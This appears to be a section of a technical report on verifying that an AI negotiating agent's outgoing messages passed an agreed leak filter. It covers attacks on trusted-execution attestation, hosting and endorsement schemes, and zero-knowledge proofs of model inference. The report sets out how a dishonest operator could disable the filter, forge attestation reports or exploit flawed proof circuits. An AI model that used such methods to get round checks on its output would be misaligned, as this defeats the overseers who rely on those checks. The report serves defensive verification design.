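In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report extracting attestation keys from Intel machines. From an AMD Zen 5 server they took the signing keys of a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk goes further than they do and credits the attack with extracting attestation keys from AMD machines too. The difference between Intel and AMD is probably due to where the attestation key is held. *TEE Anchor* lists Intel's SGX and TDX in its threat model as designs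 that hold the key in main memory, where an interposer can observe it. On AMD machines, a separate security processor signs the reports.

The chip makers did not change their position. Intel said it would not issue an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws for WireTap or Battering RAM, because it had never claimed that its memory encryption would withstand such attacks. Intel gave the same answer for DDR5 in a short announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). SC Media reports that AMD has no plans for a fix either.

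The prices cover only equipment. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how an Intel processor spreads data over its memory modules, and to modify the operating system so that the data they wanted crossed the one channel they could observe. A pump manufacturer probably employs nobody who could do this, but the research is now public, and the buyer only needs to hire one person who can repeat it.

### What the buyer gains from each kind of break

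The foundry relies on the hardware to keep its cost data secret and to make the reports accurate. An attack can break one of these protections without breaking the other.

| What the buyer gains | The foundry's cost data | The claim that the filter handled message 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading protected memory | Exposed | Still good, unless that memory holds a signing key |
| Changing protected memory | Exposed in most cases | Worthless, because the buyer can disable the filter after launch |
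| The wrapper's signing key | Safe, if the buyer gains nothing else | Worthless, if the signature is the only evidence |
| The chip's attestation key | Exposed once the foundry accepts a forged report | Worthless for any message, on any machine |

If the buyer can only read memory, the filter still runs and every report is true, but the buyer learns the $41.70 directly and can pass it on by phone.

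An attacker who can read memory can often forge signatures too, because signing keys are stored in memory. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues did not get AMD's own key, but they took keys from inside the confidential virtual machine, where the wrapper's signing key is also kept. A buyer with the wrapper's key can sign messages that never passed through the filter. The foundry could instead ask for a new attestation report with every message, which relies on a key that the interposer has not exposed.

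Losing the attestation key does the most damage. Suppose the buyer purchases one used Intel server, extracts its key, and puts the server away. When the foundry sends a nonce, the buyer forges a report on an ordinary laptop. The report contains the measurement of the agreed software, the nonce, a recent patch level and a hash that ties it to the current connection, and the buyer signs it with the extracted key. Every check succeeds, although no filter exists. The foundry then encrypts its cost data with a public key from the forged report, and the buyer can decrypt the data because it holds the matching private key.

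Stealing one server's attestation key can do damage beyond that server, even though each server has its own key. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the verifier can't know whether a stolen key produced a given report. Security engineers call this "break once, run everywhere". A counterparty that accepts any genuine Intel machine is therefore exposed to key theft from the least protected one in the world.

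The key can also be stolen before the deal is made. Elod, a user of Intel's developer forum, points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key* that somebody could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its new owner installs it. Guarding the data centre would not prevent such a theft.

A report from the buyer's own server room still has some value. The buyer's engineers can't turn off the filter, even briefly, without changing the report, and an outsider who breaks into the network can't read the protected memory by ordinary means. The report is therefore good evidence that the buyer hasn't been careless. If the buyer is willing to cheat, the report's value depends on whether the cost data are worth more to the buyer than the effort of the attack.

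### Attacks through software and firmware

Other attacks need only administrator access, which the buyer has on its own server and a cloud company has on a rented one. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk lists several such flaws in Intel's designs, including Downfall, which affected SGX in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler, which affected TDX in 2024. Heckler sends the protected machine unexpected interrupts that make its own operating system misbehave, which threatens integrity as well as secrecy.

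Researchers and auditors have reported more flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP over the past two years:

- In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. An administrator could load malicious microcode. AMD issued an update, and a confidential virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the host has installed it.
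- In October 2025, AMD published a flaw that let an administrator write to the table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists three processor generations as affected, including the newest.
- In June 2026, AMD disclosed that the host's software could make the security processor read outdated data from memory, which undermines the protection against tampering, as Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.
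- In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced fixes for an attack that runs an attacker's code on the security processor. The attack needs physical access, so it falls outside AMD's threat model, but AMD fixed it anyway as an extra layer of defence.

The fixes help the foundry only if it can see them in the report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers a further flaw, gives the minimum security firmware version as 29 for EPYC 7003 processors, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. A supplier that accepted version 22 would have to raise its minimum for the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. Version numbers are not always enough, because the August 2026 fix appears as a separate bit in the report and left the boot loader's version number unchanged on the 7003 series.

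Some attacks exploit what the measurement leaves out. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), which includes a survey of attacks on AMD's design, mentions work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables a host uses to describe its hardware to a virtual machine. These tables can contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs, but the launch measurement doesn't cover them. The buyer could therefore inject code into a machine whose measurement still matches what the foundry expects.

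Shen and Qin's own attack is the most serious for the foundry, because it produces forged AMD reports without any physical tampering. AMD's protection against outdated firmware relies on a chain of hashes that starts from a secret root seed in the chip. Leaving out some details, the chain is

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with version number *v* receives the value s_v, from which the chip derives its attestation key. Version 29 can compute s₂₈ by hashing s₂₉, but version 28 can't compute s₂₉ because reversing the hash is infeasible. A buyer that breaks into old firmware should therefore get only old keys, which the foundry rejects.

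Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors (the EPYC 7003 series, known as Milan). With it they could compute the key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released. They needed full control of the host's software and had to be able to replace its firmware, which an owner can do through the server's remote management port.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. The first step of the attack loads unauthorized code through a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that step as a legacy attack, impossible on firmware from 2021 onwards. When Shen and Qin reported the theft of the seed in April 2026, AMD replied that an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary", since the attack depends on the older flaw. That reply would satisfy an owner who keeps its own server up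 to date, but it doesn't help the foundry, because the chip's built-in boot code can't be changed and will still load the old firmware. A dishonest buyer can reinstall that firmware, take the seed, and sign reports that show the newest firmware version. The foundry should refuse Milan processors unless it has good reason to trust whoever controls the host.

### What patches and revocation repair

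Raising the minimum firmware version after an update also blocks keys stolen earlier, because the attestation key changes with the update on both Intel and AMD machines. The stolen key's certificate still shows the old version, which is below the new minimum. This fix fails if the thief can compute the new key from what they already have, as is possible on Milan.

An update can't fix the deterministic encryption, because it is built into the processor's circuits. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode fix was impossible. If the buyer's machine gets a new key and certificate, the buyer can extract the new key the same way.

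If a particular key is stolen, the chip maker can revoke it. Intel runs a service that gives verifiers certificates, revocation lists and current patch levels, and the foundry should check the revocation list before it accepts a report. But a chip maker can revoke a key only after it learns of the theft. A company has good reason to report a key stolen by a criminal, but here the buyer would be stealing the key from its own machine and would not report it.

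Neither remedy can recover cost data that the foundry has already released in response to a forged report. Old reports also lose value once a key theft is discovered, because the foundry usually can't establish when the buyer first had the key. Reports received before the earliest possible date of the theft remain good evidence, so the foundry should record when each one arrives.

### Putting the machine out of the buyer's reach

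The obvious remedy is to have a third party host the server. Rezabek and colleagues assume both sides can trust the data centre because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its customers' machines than it could gain. That seems right when the host is a large cloud company and only the price of castings is at stake. It is weaker if the buyer is one of the cloud company's biggest customers, or if a technician, who doesn't bear the loss of reputation, would accept a bribe. The foundry also needs to know whether the buyer has rented an ordinary confidential virtual machine or a whole server. The cloud company runs the host software beneath a virtual machine, but a buyer who rents the whole server runs that software and can attempt the software attacks without entering the building.

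The foundry could host the server itself, but then the buyer would have to worry about the foundry learning its private prompts and highest acceptable price.

Hosting helps only if the foundry can verify it, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't allow. Several schemes make this possible by using each processor's unique identifier. In *TEE Anchor*, the host signs a certificate for each of its processors. The foundry checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report, or in the chip maker's certificate, with the one the host has certified. The additional check took about five milliseconds in the paper's tests.

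This also limits the damage from a stolen attestation key. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, and the processor in the buyer's used server is not on the host's list. To forge a report, the buyer would need the key of a listed machine. The foundry now has to trust the host's physical security and staff. It also has to trust the host's purchasing, because a processor's key may have been stolen before the host bought it.

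AMD offers cloud providers something similar, a signing key that identifies the provider in each report, but it works only for AMD's processors. Shen and Qin add that this key reaches the machine through a channel that the chip's own key protects, so the scheme is no more secure than the chip's key.

Intel's counterpart is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), who specify its format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The signer need not be the owner, and the counterparty must decide separately which signers to accept. The foundry should insist on a signature from the data centre's operator, because an endorsement that the buyer signs for its own server shows only that the buyer has access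 to the server.

The endorsements can also become outdated before they expire. Intel's tool gives them a lifetime of five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. If a host sells a server after two years and does nothing else, the new owner has a machine whose endorsement is valid for three more years. Bronk and colleagues advise signers to keep lifetimes short and recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, which gives it a new identity that the old endorsement doesn't match. TEE Anchor lets the host publish a list of withdrawn certificates without waiting for the chip maker to act.

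Rezabek and colleagues' own scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds evidence about the host's software from the server's TPM, which signs its record of the boot process with a key that the cloud provider has certified. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key into its attestation report, and the foundry checks that the two records match. Unlike an ownership certificate, this can show that a buyer who rents a whole server has not altered the software beneath the virtual machine.

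The additional evidence has drawbacks. *TEE Anchor* cites signing times of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one, and notes that TPMs have their own security flaws. Cloud providers must also give customers access to the TPM, and Flashbots says some are unwilling to. The prototype runs on Intel TDX in Google's cloud, and AMD's reports currently lack the registers that the comparison needs. Flashbots also says the design assumes that the processor's own attestation is sound. A foundry worried about a stolen Intel key should therefore still check the processor's identifier.

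The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may have to visit a machine before it is added, and a majority must vote to add it. The foundry would then trust a majority of the members instead of one host. This suits networks that anyone can join, where no single company is acceptable to everybody. For one negotiation, it would be simpler for the foundry to send its own engineer to the data centre to record the processor's identifier, and then accept no other machine.

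### Two chip makers, or better memory

The foundry could also require evidence from two chip makers. The buyer would run the agent and the filter on an Intel machine, then send each message through a second copy of the filter on an AMD machine. Recipients would accept a message only if it came with valid reports from both machines.

Suppose the buyer has a 10 per cent chance of being able to break each machine, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it can forge both reports is then only 1 per cent. But if both machines hold the cost data, the buyer needs to break only one of them to read it, and the chance of a leak rises to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). The second machine should therefore receive only the outgoing messages, which keeps the risk to the cost data at 10 per cent.

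It is doubtful that two machines are independent sources if both are in the buyer's building. Intel and AMD both encrypt memory deterministically, and in TEE.fail Chuang and colleagues attacked both with their interposer. Two machines in data centres owned by different companies would be a better test. An Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU in the same server don't count as two independent sources, because TEE.fail defeated both with only Intel's key.

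Better memory protection would remove the weakness, but the improvements available now are only partial. Against attacks such as Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses, Intel recommends an integrity mode available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The mode attaches a check value to data in memory so the processor can detect tampering. It doesn't stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic, and TEE.fail worked on both processor families. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but the ciphertext still travels over the memory bus, where Chuang and colleagues read it.

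A full repair would require encryption that changes with every write, as in the old SGX, but for a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues regard this as an open research problem and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. With present hardware, the foundry must rely on whoever controls physical access to the server room to protect it against a dishonest owner.

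## Zero-knowledge proofs that the filter or the model ran

If the foundry can't trust whoever controls the server room, it can ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the filter ran. The buyer may then run the filter on any machine, even one it has tampered with, because the foundry checks only a file that arrives with the message. The obstacle is that producing the proof takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of the overhead of such proofs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

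### The statement to be proved

The buyer has to prove a mathematical statement, and the foundry should read that statement as carefully as it would read a wrapper's source code. For a message *r*, the statement is

there exist F and B such that Commit(F) = c_F, Commit(B) = c_B and F(r, B) = allow

Here F is the filter, B is any private data the filter consults, and c_F and c_B are cryptographic commitments that the foundry already holds. The foundry sees *r* and the two commitments, but not F or B.

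Without c_F, the statement would prove nothing useful, because the buyer could use a filter that allows everything. The buyer must not be able to choose the private data freely either. Suppose the filter allows an offer only if the buyer's account can cover it, and the buyer offers $176,000 for 4,000 castings at $44 each. If the buyer could commit to any balance, it would commit to a large one. The bank therefore has to sign the balance and the date, and the proof has to include a check of the bank's signature. The foundry then learns that the account holds at least $176,000, but not that it holds $310,000.

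The statement being proved doesn't involve the agent, because the filter's verdict on message 17 depends on the message, not on whether the agent or a person wrote it. The buyer therefore has to prove only the filter's computation. This saves a great deal of work when the agent's model is far larger than the filter, and if that model is closed, the buyer doesn't need its owner's cooperation.

The remaining work depends on the filter. Suppose the filter is a list of 50 forbidden strings, each six characters long, and a message has 2,000 characters. Comparing every string with every position takes about 600,000 character comparisons. If the filter is instead a classifier with 8 billion parameters, the size of the standard version of Llama Guard 3, it uses each parameter about once per token. A 500-token message then takes about four trillion multiplications, more than six million times as many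 operations. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based system that needs 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to a table of 2²⁸ values and prove a claim about it. At that rate, a table with one entry per character comparison would take about a second. The real circuit would need several entries per comparison, but the string filter should still be practical to prove on an ordinary server. The classifier is much harder to prove, and most research on proofs for language models concerns networks of that kind.

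If the filter is public and uses no private data, the foundry can run it on the messages it receives and needs no proof. A proof is useful when something must stay hidden, such as the message itself. In the numbered log described earlier, each entry contains a commitment to a message's text. The buyer could prove that the text committed to in entry 23 passes the filter without showing the foundry what it wrote to a rival.

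### From a program to equations

Before a proof system can handle a program, software must translate it into a circuit, a long list of simple equations that all hold only if the program ran correctly. The buyer runs the filter, records every intermediate value, and proves that it knows values, called the witness, that satisfy every equation.

The equations use a finite field, which in the simplest case means whole numbers that wrap around at a prime *p*. If *p* is 97, then 50 + 60 = 13. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so two machines always get the same answer. Language models normally compute with fractions, so the buyer first multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.137 becomes 35.

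Some operations are easier to check than to carry out. a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance*, an explainer by a venture capital firm's research arm, gives division as an example. The buyer supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* for *x* divided by *y*, and the circuit checks that x = qy + r instead of doing the division. This keeps the circuit small but makes it rely on values chosen by the buyer, the party it is meant to constrain.

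The buyer also commits to the filter's weights once and reuses that commitment for every message. The commitment lets the buyer later prove what value the committed data give at a particular point without revealing the rest, which a plain hash of a file does not allow.

### A sumcheck by hand

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix multiplication. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum:

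C(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) · B(k, j)

A protocol called sumcheck lets the foundry check such a sum without adding up the terms. The following example is small enough to do by hand. Let

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ + 1

The buyer claims that the values of g at the four points where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 add up to 9. They are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the claim is true. The foundry checks it as follows, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

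1. The buyer adds up over x₂ only, leaves x₁ as an unknown X, and sends the result: (2X + 1) + (3X + 1) = 5X + 2.
2. The foundry checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 2 + 7 = 9. It then picks a random number, say 3, and works out 5·3 + 2 = 17. The new claim is that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 17.
3. The buyer sets x₁ to 3, leaves x₂ as the unknown, and sends 3X + 7.
4. The foundry checks that 7 + 10 = 17. It picks another random number, say 5, and gets 3·5 + 7 = 22.
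5. The foundry works out g at that single point: g(3, 5) = 6 + 15 + 1 = 22. The values match, so it accepts.

Suppose the buyer had claimed a total of 10. It would need to send a first line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 6X + 2. This meets the true line, 5X + 2, only at X = 0. At the foundry's random number, 3, the false line gives 20 and the true one gives 17, so the buyer now has to defend another false claim, that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 20. It could send 6X + 7, since 7 + 13 = 20, but at X = 5 that gives 37, while the foundry finds that g(3, 5) is 22. The lie would go undetected only if one of the foundry's random numbers fell where a false line meets the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so with two rounds and 97 possible numbers, the chance is at most about 2 per cent. Real systems choose from so many numbers that the chance is negligible.

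Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds and a sum of a million takes 20. The buyer must still process every term, while the foundry does a few additions per round and one evaluation at the end. For a private filter, the foundry can't do that evaluation because it involves the weights, so the buyer supplies the value and proves that it agrees with the commitment.

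The lines in the example reveal something about g, so a real zero-knowledge system adds random masks to them.

### Non-linear functions and the chain of layers

Between its matrix products, a language model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are inefficient to write as equations in a finite field. Proof systems replace them with public tables of inputs and outputs. The two sides fix each table in advance, and the buyer proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which proves a model's computation one layer at a time, uses tables with 65,536 entries. Its table for GELU, a function common in language models, differs from the exact values by 0.026 per cent on average.

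The proof must also connect the model's layers. In many systems, it works backwards from the verdict. The buyer's claim about the last layer's output reduces to a claim about that layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output, and so on back to the message. NanoZK instead gives each layer its own proof and links the layers by hashes. For a 32-layer model, Wang calculates that a false proof has at most about a 3 × 10⁻³⁷ chance of passing. This bound holds only if the foundry checks every layer, since the buyer could cheat in any layer the foundry skips.

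In the worked example, the foundry had to reply in every round, which would be impractical for a filter with thousands of sums. Most systems therefore use the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the buyer computes each "random" number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. This turns the exchange into a single file, and the buyer can't steer the numbers if the hash behaves like a random choice. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which adapts the language model DeepSeek to such proofs, uses this method.

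Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so long. AI chips multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while the field elements in many proof systems have about 256. The witness is also much larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value. One prover allocated 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, and it could run on one GPU only because it handled the layers one at a time. Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found no single bottleneck that better hardware could remove. In zkLLM, proving values from the committed data took the most time for a text of 1,024 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens recomputing the model in the finite field took longer.

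### One proof for a whole text

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system to handle models of a useful size. According to the figures Xia and colleagues collected, it needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens.

A language model writes one token at a time, with a new pass for each, but a prover does not have to follow that order. Proving a 2,000-token answer therefore requires far less work than producing 2,000 separate proofs, which would take more than 18 days at 803 seconds each.

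A model chooses each token using only the tokens before it, so once the text is finished, a single pass can compute the model's predictions at every position. The proof must also show that each token in the answer is the one the model would have chosen, for example the one with the highest score. One pass covers up to 2,048 tokens of prompt and answer together. At zkLLM's speed, an answer that fits within that limit takes about 13 minutes to prove, plus the time to check the token choices.

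*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to everything an agent writes during a task. Proving a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took about three and a half minutes, or 0.40 seconds per token. Proving each token separately with an earlier system, zkGPT, would have taken nearly two days, 767 times as long. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds instead of 73 minutes. The method requires the model's numbers to be rounded the same way whatever the text, presumably because a pass over the finished text might otherwise round differently from the original run.

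The problem hardly arises for a filter. A classifier reads the whole message and outputs only a word or two, so the proof has to cover little more than one forward pass.

### Reported speeds

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generates proofs for GPT-2 on a server without a GPU, at least 185 times as fast as the two earlier systems in its comparison. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) objects that zkGPT covers only part of the computation for one token, and describes its own system as the first to prove a complete output. Two companies have since reported results for much larger models. Attestable, an Israeli start-up, announced its figures in August 2026, and Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November. The table gives each developer's own figures.

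| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT | One pass of GPT-2 | Server processor | 21.8 s |
| DeepProve | Complete outputs of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Server processor | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Complete outputs of Gemma 3 (270 million) | Server processor | 86 tokens a minute |
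| zkAgent | A 512-token transcript from GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.40 s per token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion), up to 16,000 tokens | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion), up to 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | 110 tokens a second |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they differ in hardware, level of security and what they leave out. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM's public code on a 7-billion-parameter model, a 2,048-token pass took 47.8 seconds. Model size alone can't explain the difference between that and the 803 seconds for a model twice as large.

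Model size matters most for a filter. An 8-billion-parameter classifier is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 and 30 times that of the Gemma model that DeepProve handled. Gailly and colleagues report that spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute, but Xia and colleagues could not get it to prove a 7-billion-parameter model on any of their machines. Even on the Gemma model, DeepProve's RAM use grew from 60 gigabytes at 64 tokens to 260 gigabytes at 1,024 tokens.

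zkAgent adds something that the foundry may value more than speed. It can include evidence about the agent's tool calls in the same proof, using either a Web Proof of what an outside server returned or a separate proof that a tool's program ran correctly. Wang and colleagues proved a coding assistant's run in 99.74 seconds, and the proof took 0.28 seconds to check.

### Two company results on large models

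In CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, claims a significant breakthrough in zero-knowledge proofs, and Attestable's launch post says the company has solved a problem considered impossible. Its technical post makes more modest claims. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of both posts by the Italian technology company noze, points out that the technical post calls the benchmarks alpha results and limits the text to 16,000 tokens. Gemma 4 itself can handle 256,000.

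The speed of 53 tokens a second is for a single text of 16,000 tokens. Attestable reports 77 tokens a second for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are between 4 and 8 megabytes and take less than a second to check. But the company hasn't said which proof system it uses or how it calculated its claimed security level, and noze found nothing that would let an outsider repeat the test. Xia and colleagues include the figure in their survey but note that it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review. No one has independently checked it so far, and the foundry couldn't rely on a proof whose rules it can't read.

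FlashProve is easier to examine because its code is public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that anyone can run it on a machine with one GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* called such proofs infeasible for large models. FlashProve makes that judgment look out of date, at least for short texts and one type of model.

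That type is the mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for any one token, and the prover works only on those. Proving still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) summarizes.

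### Forty messages through a proved filter

FlashProve's main benchmark resembles a filter check. In it, FlashProve proved one generated token per request, within a window of 1,024 tokens, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The two firms could prompt Maverick to judge whether a message reveals the foundry's costs and answer "allow" or "block". A 500-token message would leave room for about 500 tokens of instructions.

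At 110 tokens a second, a full window takes about nine seconds to prove, so the buyer would need around six minutes to prove 40 messages. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. If every message had a proof, the foundry would spend about 11 minutes checking them and would receive 750 megabytes of proofs for 80 kilobytes of text. Neither the checking time nor the amount of data matters in a negotiation that lasts several days, but both would matter for a trading agent that sends a hundred messages a minute.

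The buyer needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before the first message. The foundry then has to find out which model the 6.5-megabyte commitment belongs to. Maverick's weights are public, so the foundry can compute the commitment itself and compare the results. If the buyer had trained a secret filter, the foundry would know only that the same filter judged every message, not whether it worked well.

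*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for auditing a model whose weights stay secret. The owner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the owner can't train the model on those questions. The owner then proves the score that the committed model gets. The foundry could test a secret filter this way with its 200 leaking messages. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof for one 512-token text took 131 seconds, so 200 proofs would take more than seven hours. A complete proof would take longer, because that time covers only the operations Liang and colleagues benchmarked.

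Unlike the enclave test described earlier, this one requires the buyer to see the test messages in order to compute the proof. If the filter catches 180 of the 200, the buyer learns 20 ways of leaking a price that the filter will miss. The foundry should consider these failures when it decides whether to accept the filter.

### How an accepted proof can still be wrong

Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement about the circuit, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit describes the filter. In a16z crypto's division example, checking x = qy + r is not enough, because 17 divided by 3 could then be 5 with remainder 2, or 0 with remainder 17. The circuit must also check that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. Suppose the filter gives each of a message's 10 sentences a risk score and blocks the message if the average is above 5. A message with a total score of 90 has an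 average of 9, so the filter should block it. If the programmer forgot the second check, the buyer can supply a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 90. Every equation still holds, so the buyer gets a valid proof that the filter allowed the message. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an honest prover always supplies the right quotient.

Formal verification offers a remedy. Nethermind's *Proof of concept formal verification of SP1 ZK chips* describes extracting the equations from one component of SP1, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, and using the proof language Lean to show that they describe addition and subtraction. FlashProve's developers proved the soundness of their whole protocol in Lean and wrote a slow reference verifier covered by that theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the fast verifier that people would use in practice, though the two verifiers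 agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

The prover's code has no formal verification either. This should concern the buyer more than the foundry, because a faulty prover could reveal the private data. The foundry is less affected because soundness has to hold even if the buyer writes its own malicious prover. Anthropic also warns that proving time might leak information about the weights.

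Rounding causes a different problem, because a correct proof may describe a slightly different model. FlashProve proves a version of Maverick that uses whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports that researchers compared this version with 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software, and none matched on every token. This matters less for a filter that gives a one-word verdict. If the two versions agreed on 98 per cent of tokens, a 300-token reply would match throughout only about once in 430 times, but a one-word verdict would match 98 per cent of the time. The mismatches would probably fall on borderline messages, which a dishonest buyer would look for.

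Other developers report smaller effects. Wang measured almost no change in NanoZK's average ability to predict text, though a borderline verdict could still change. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still lists possible loss of precision among the main difficulties of proving language models. According to noze, Attestable's technical post is inconsistent about how much of the computation is rounded.

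The simplest solution is for the firms to define the agreed filter as the whole-number version and run all their tests on it. This version also always gives the same verdict on the same message, so the buyer can't resubmit a blocked message until it passes. FlashProve offers a looser check, suited to ordinary software, that accepts some tokens other than the highest-scoring one. A foundry should be wary of using this check for a filter, because if "allow" and "block" have nearly equal scores, it might accept either, leaving the choice to the buyer.

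The hash that replaces the foundry's random numbers can fail to stop a false claim. In the worked example, a buyer who knew that the first number would be 0 could have claimed a total of 10, because 6X + 2 and 5X + 2 are equal there. The hash is meant to prevent this by making the number depend on what the buyer has already sent. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this can fail in a standard protocol that chains sumchecks through the layers of a circuit. The attack uses a circuit that computes the same hash function, so the circuit can compute the coming number and produce an error that cancels at that point. The attack works for any hash function the designers choose.

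They also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, someone can build a second circuit that behaves identically on every input, but for which a verifier will accept a false proof of that output. The foundry couldn't detect the difference by testing the circuit. Xia and colleagues place most provers for large models in the broad family that uses chained sumchecks, so the result is relevant to language models. However, the attack requires a specially built circuit and doesn't break proofs about ordinary ones.

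The attack is unlikely in most uses of these proofs because a neutral developer writes the circuit, but here the party under suspicion may have written it. The foundry should insist on a circuit that public software generates from a published description of the filter, and have somebody check it for a hash function. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, doesn't need one, but a filter that checks a bank's signature does. In that case, whoever inspects the circuit has to make sure that the filter's hash function isn't the one that generates the proof's random numbers.

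### Messages that come with no proof

Even a perfect proof covers only the message it comes with, as an attestation report does. If the buyer emails the $41.70 figure to a rival, it can't attach a proof, because the filter would have blocked the message, but the rival still receives the email.

The statement F(r, B) = allow concerns a particular message. It is true whether the buyer ran the filter before sending the message, a week later, or only because the foundry asked. The delay doesn't harm the foundry if the message is allowed. If the filter would block the message, the proof system ensures that no valid proof will ever exist, but it can't stop the buyer from sending the message.

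A proof can replace the wrapper's signing key for offers and payments, where the recipient has a reason to refuse unproved messages. The proved statement should include the recipient, the message number and the foundry's nonce, so that the buyer can't reuse an old proof. Unlike attestation, this protects the foundry even if the buyer owns the machine and has an interposer on its memory.

A zero-knowledge proof does much less to protect the cost data. Wang notes that NanoZK hides information from the verifier but not from the prover, who needs the data to run the computation. The buyer is the prover here, so its staff could read the foundry's figures on their own screens and pass them on by phone. Without a protected wrapper to number the messages, a proof about the log also can't show that the log is complete. The buyer can prove that all 40 listed messages passed the filter, but it writes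 the list itself and can leave a message out.

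## Checking by re-running and by samples

A zero-knowledge proof is slow to produce because it covers every step of the filter's computation. In a method that takes less computation, the buyer records what the filter did, and the supplier or an auditor repeats some of the work and compares the results. If the filter is Llama Guard 3, which took about half a second per text in Jin and colleagues' tests, an auditor could re-run it on all 40 messages in about 20 seconds.

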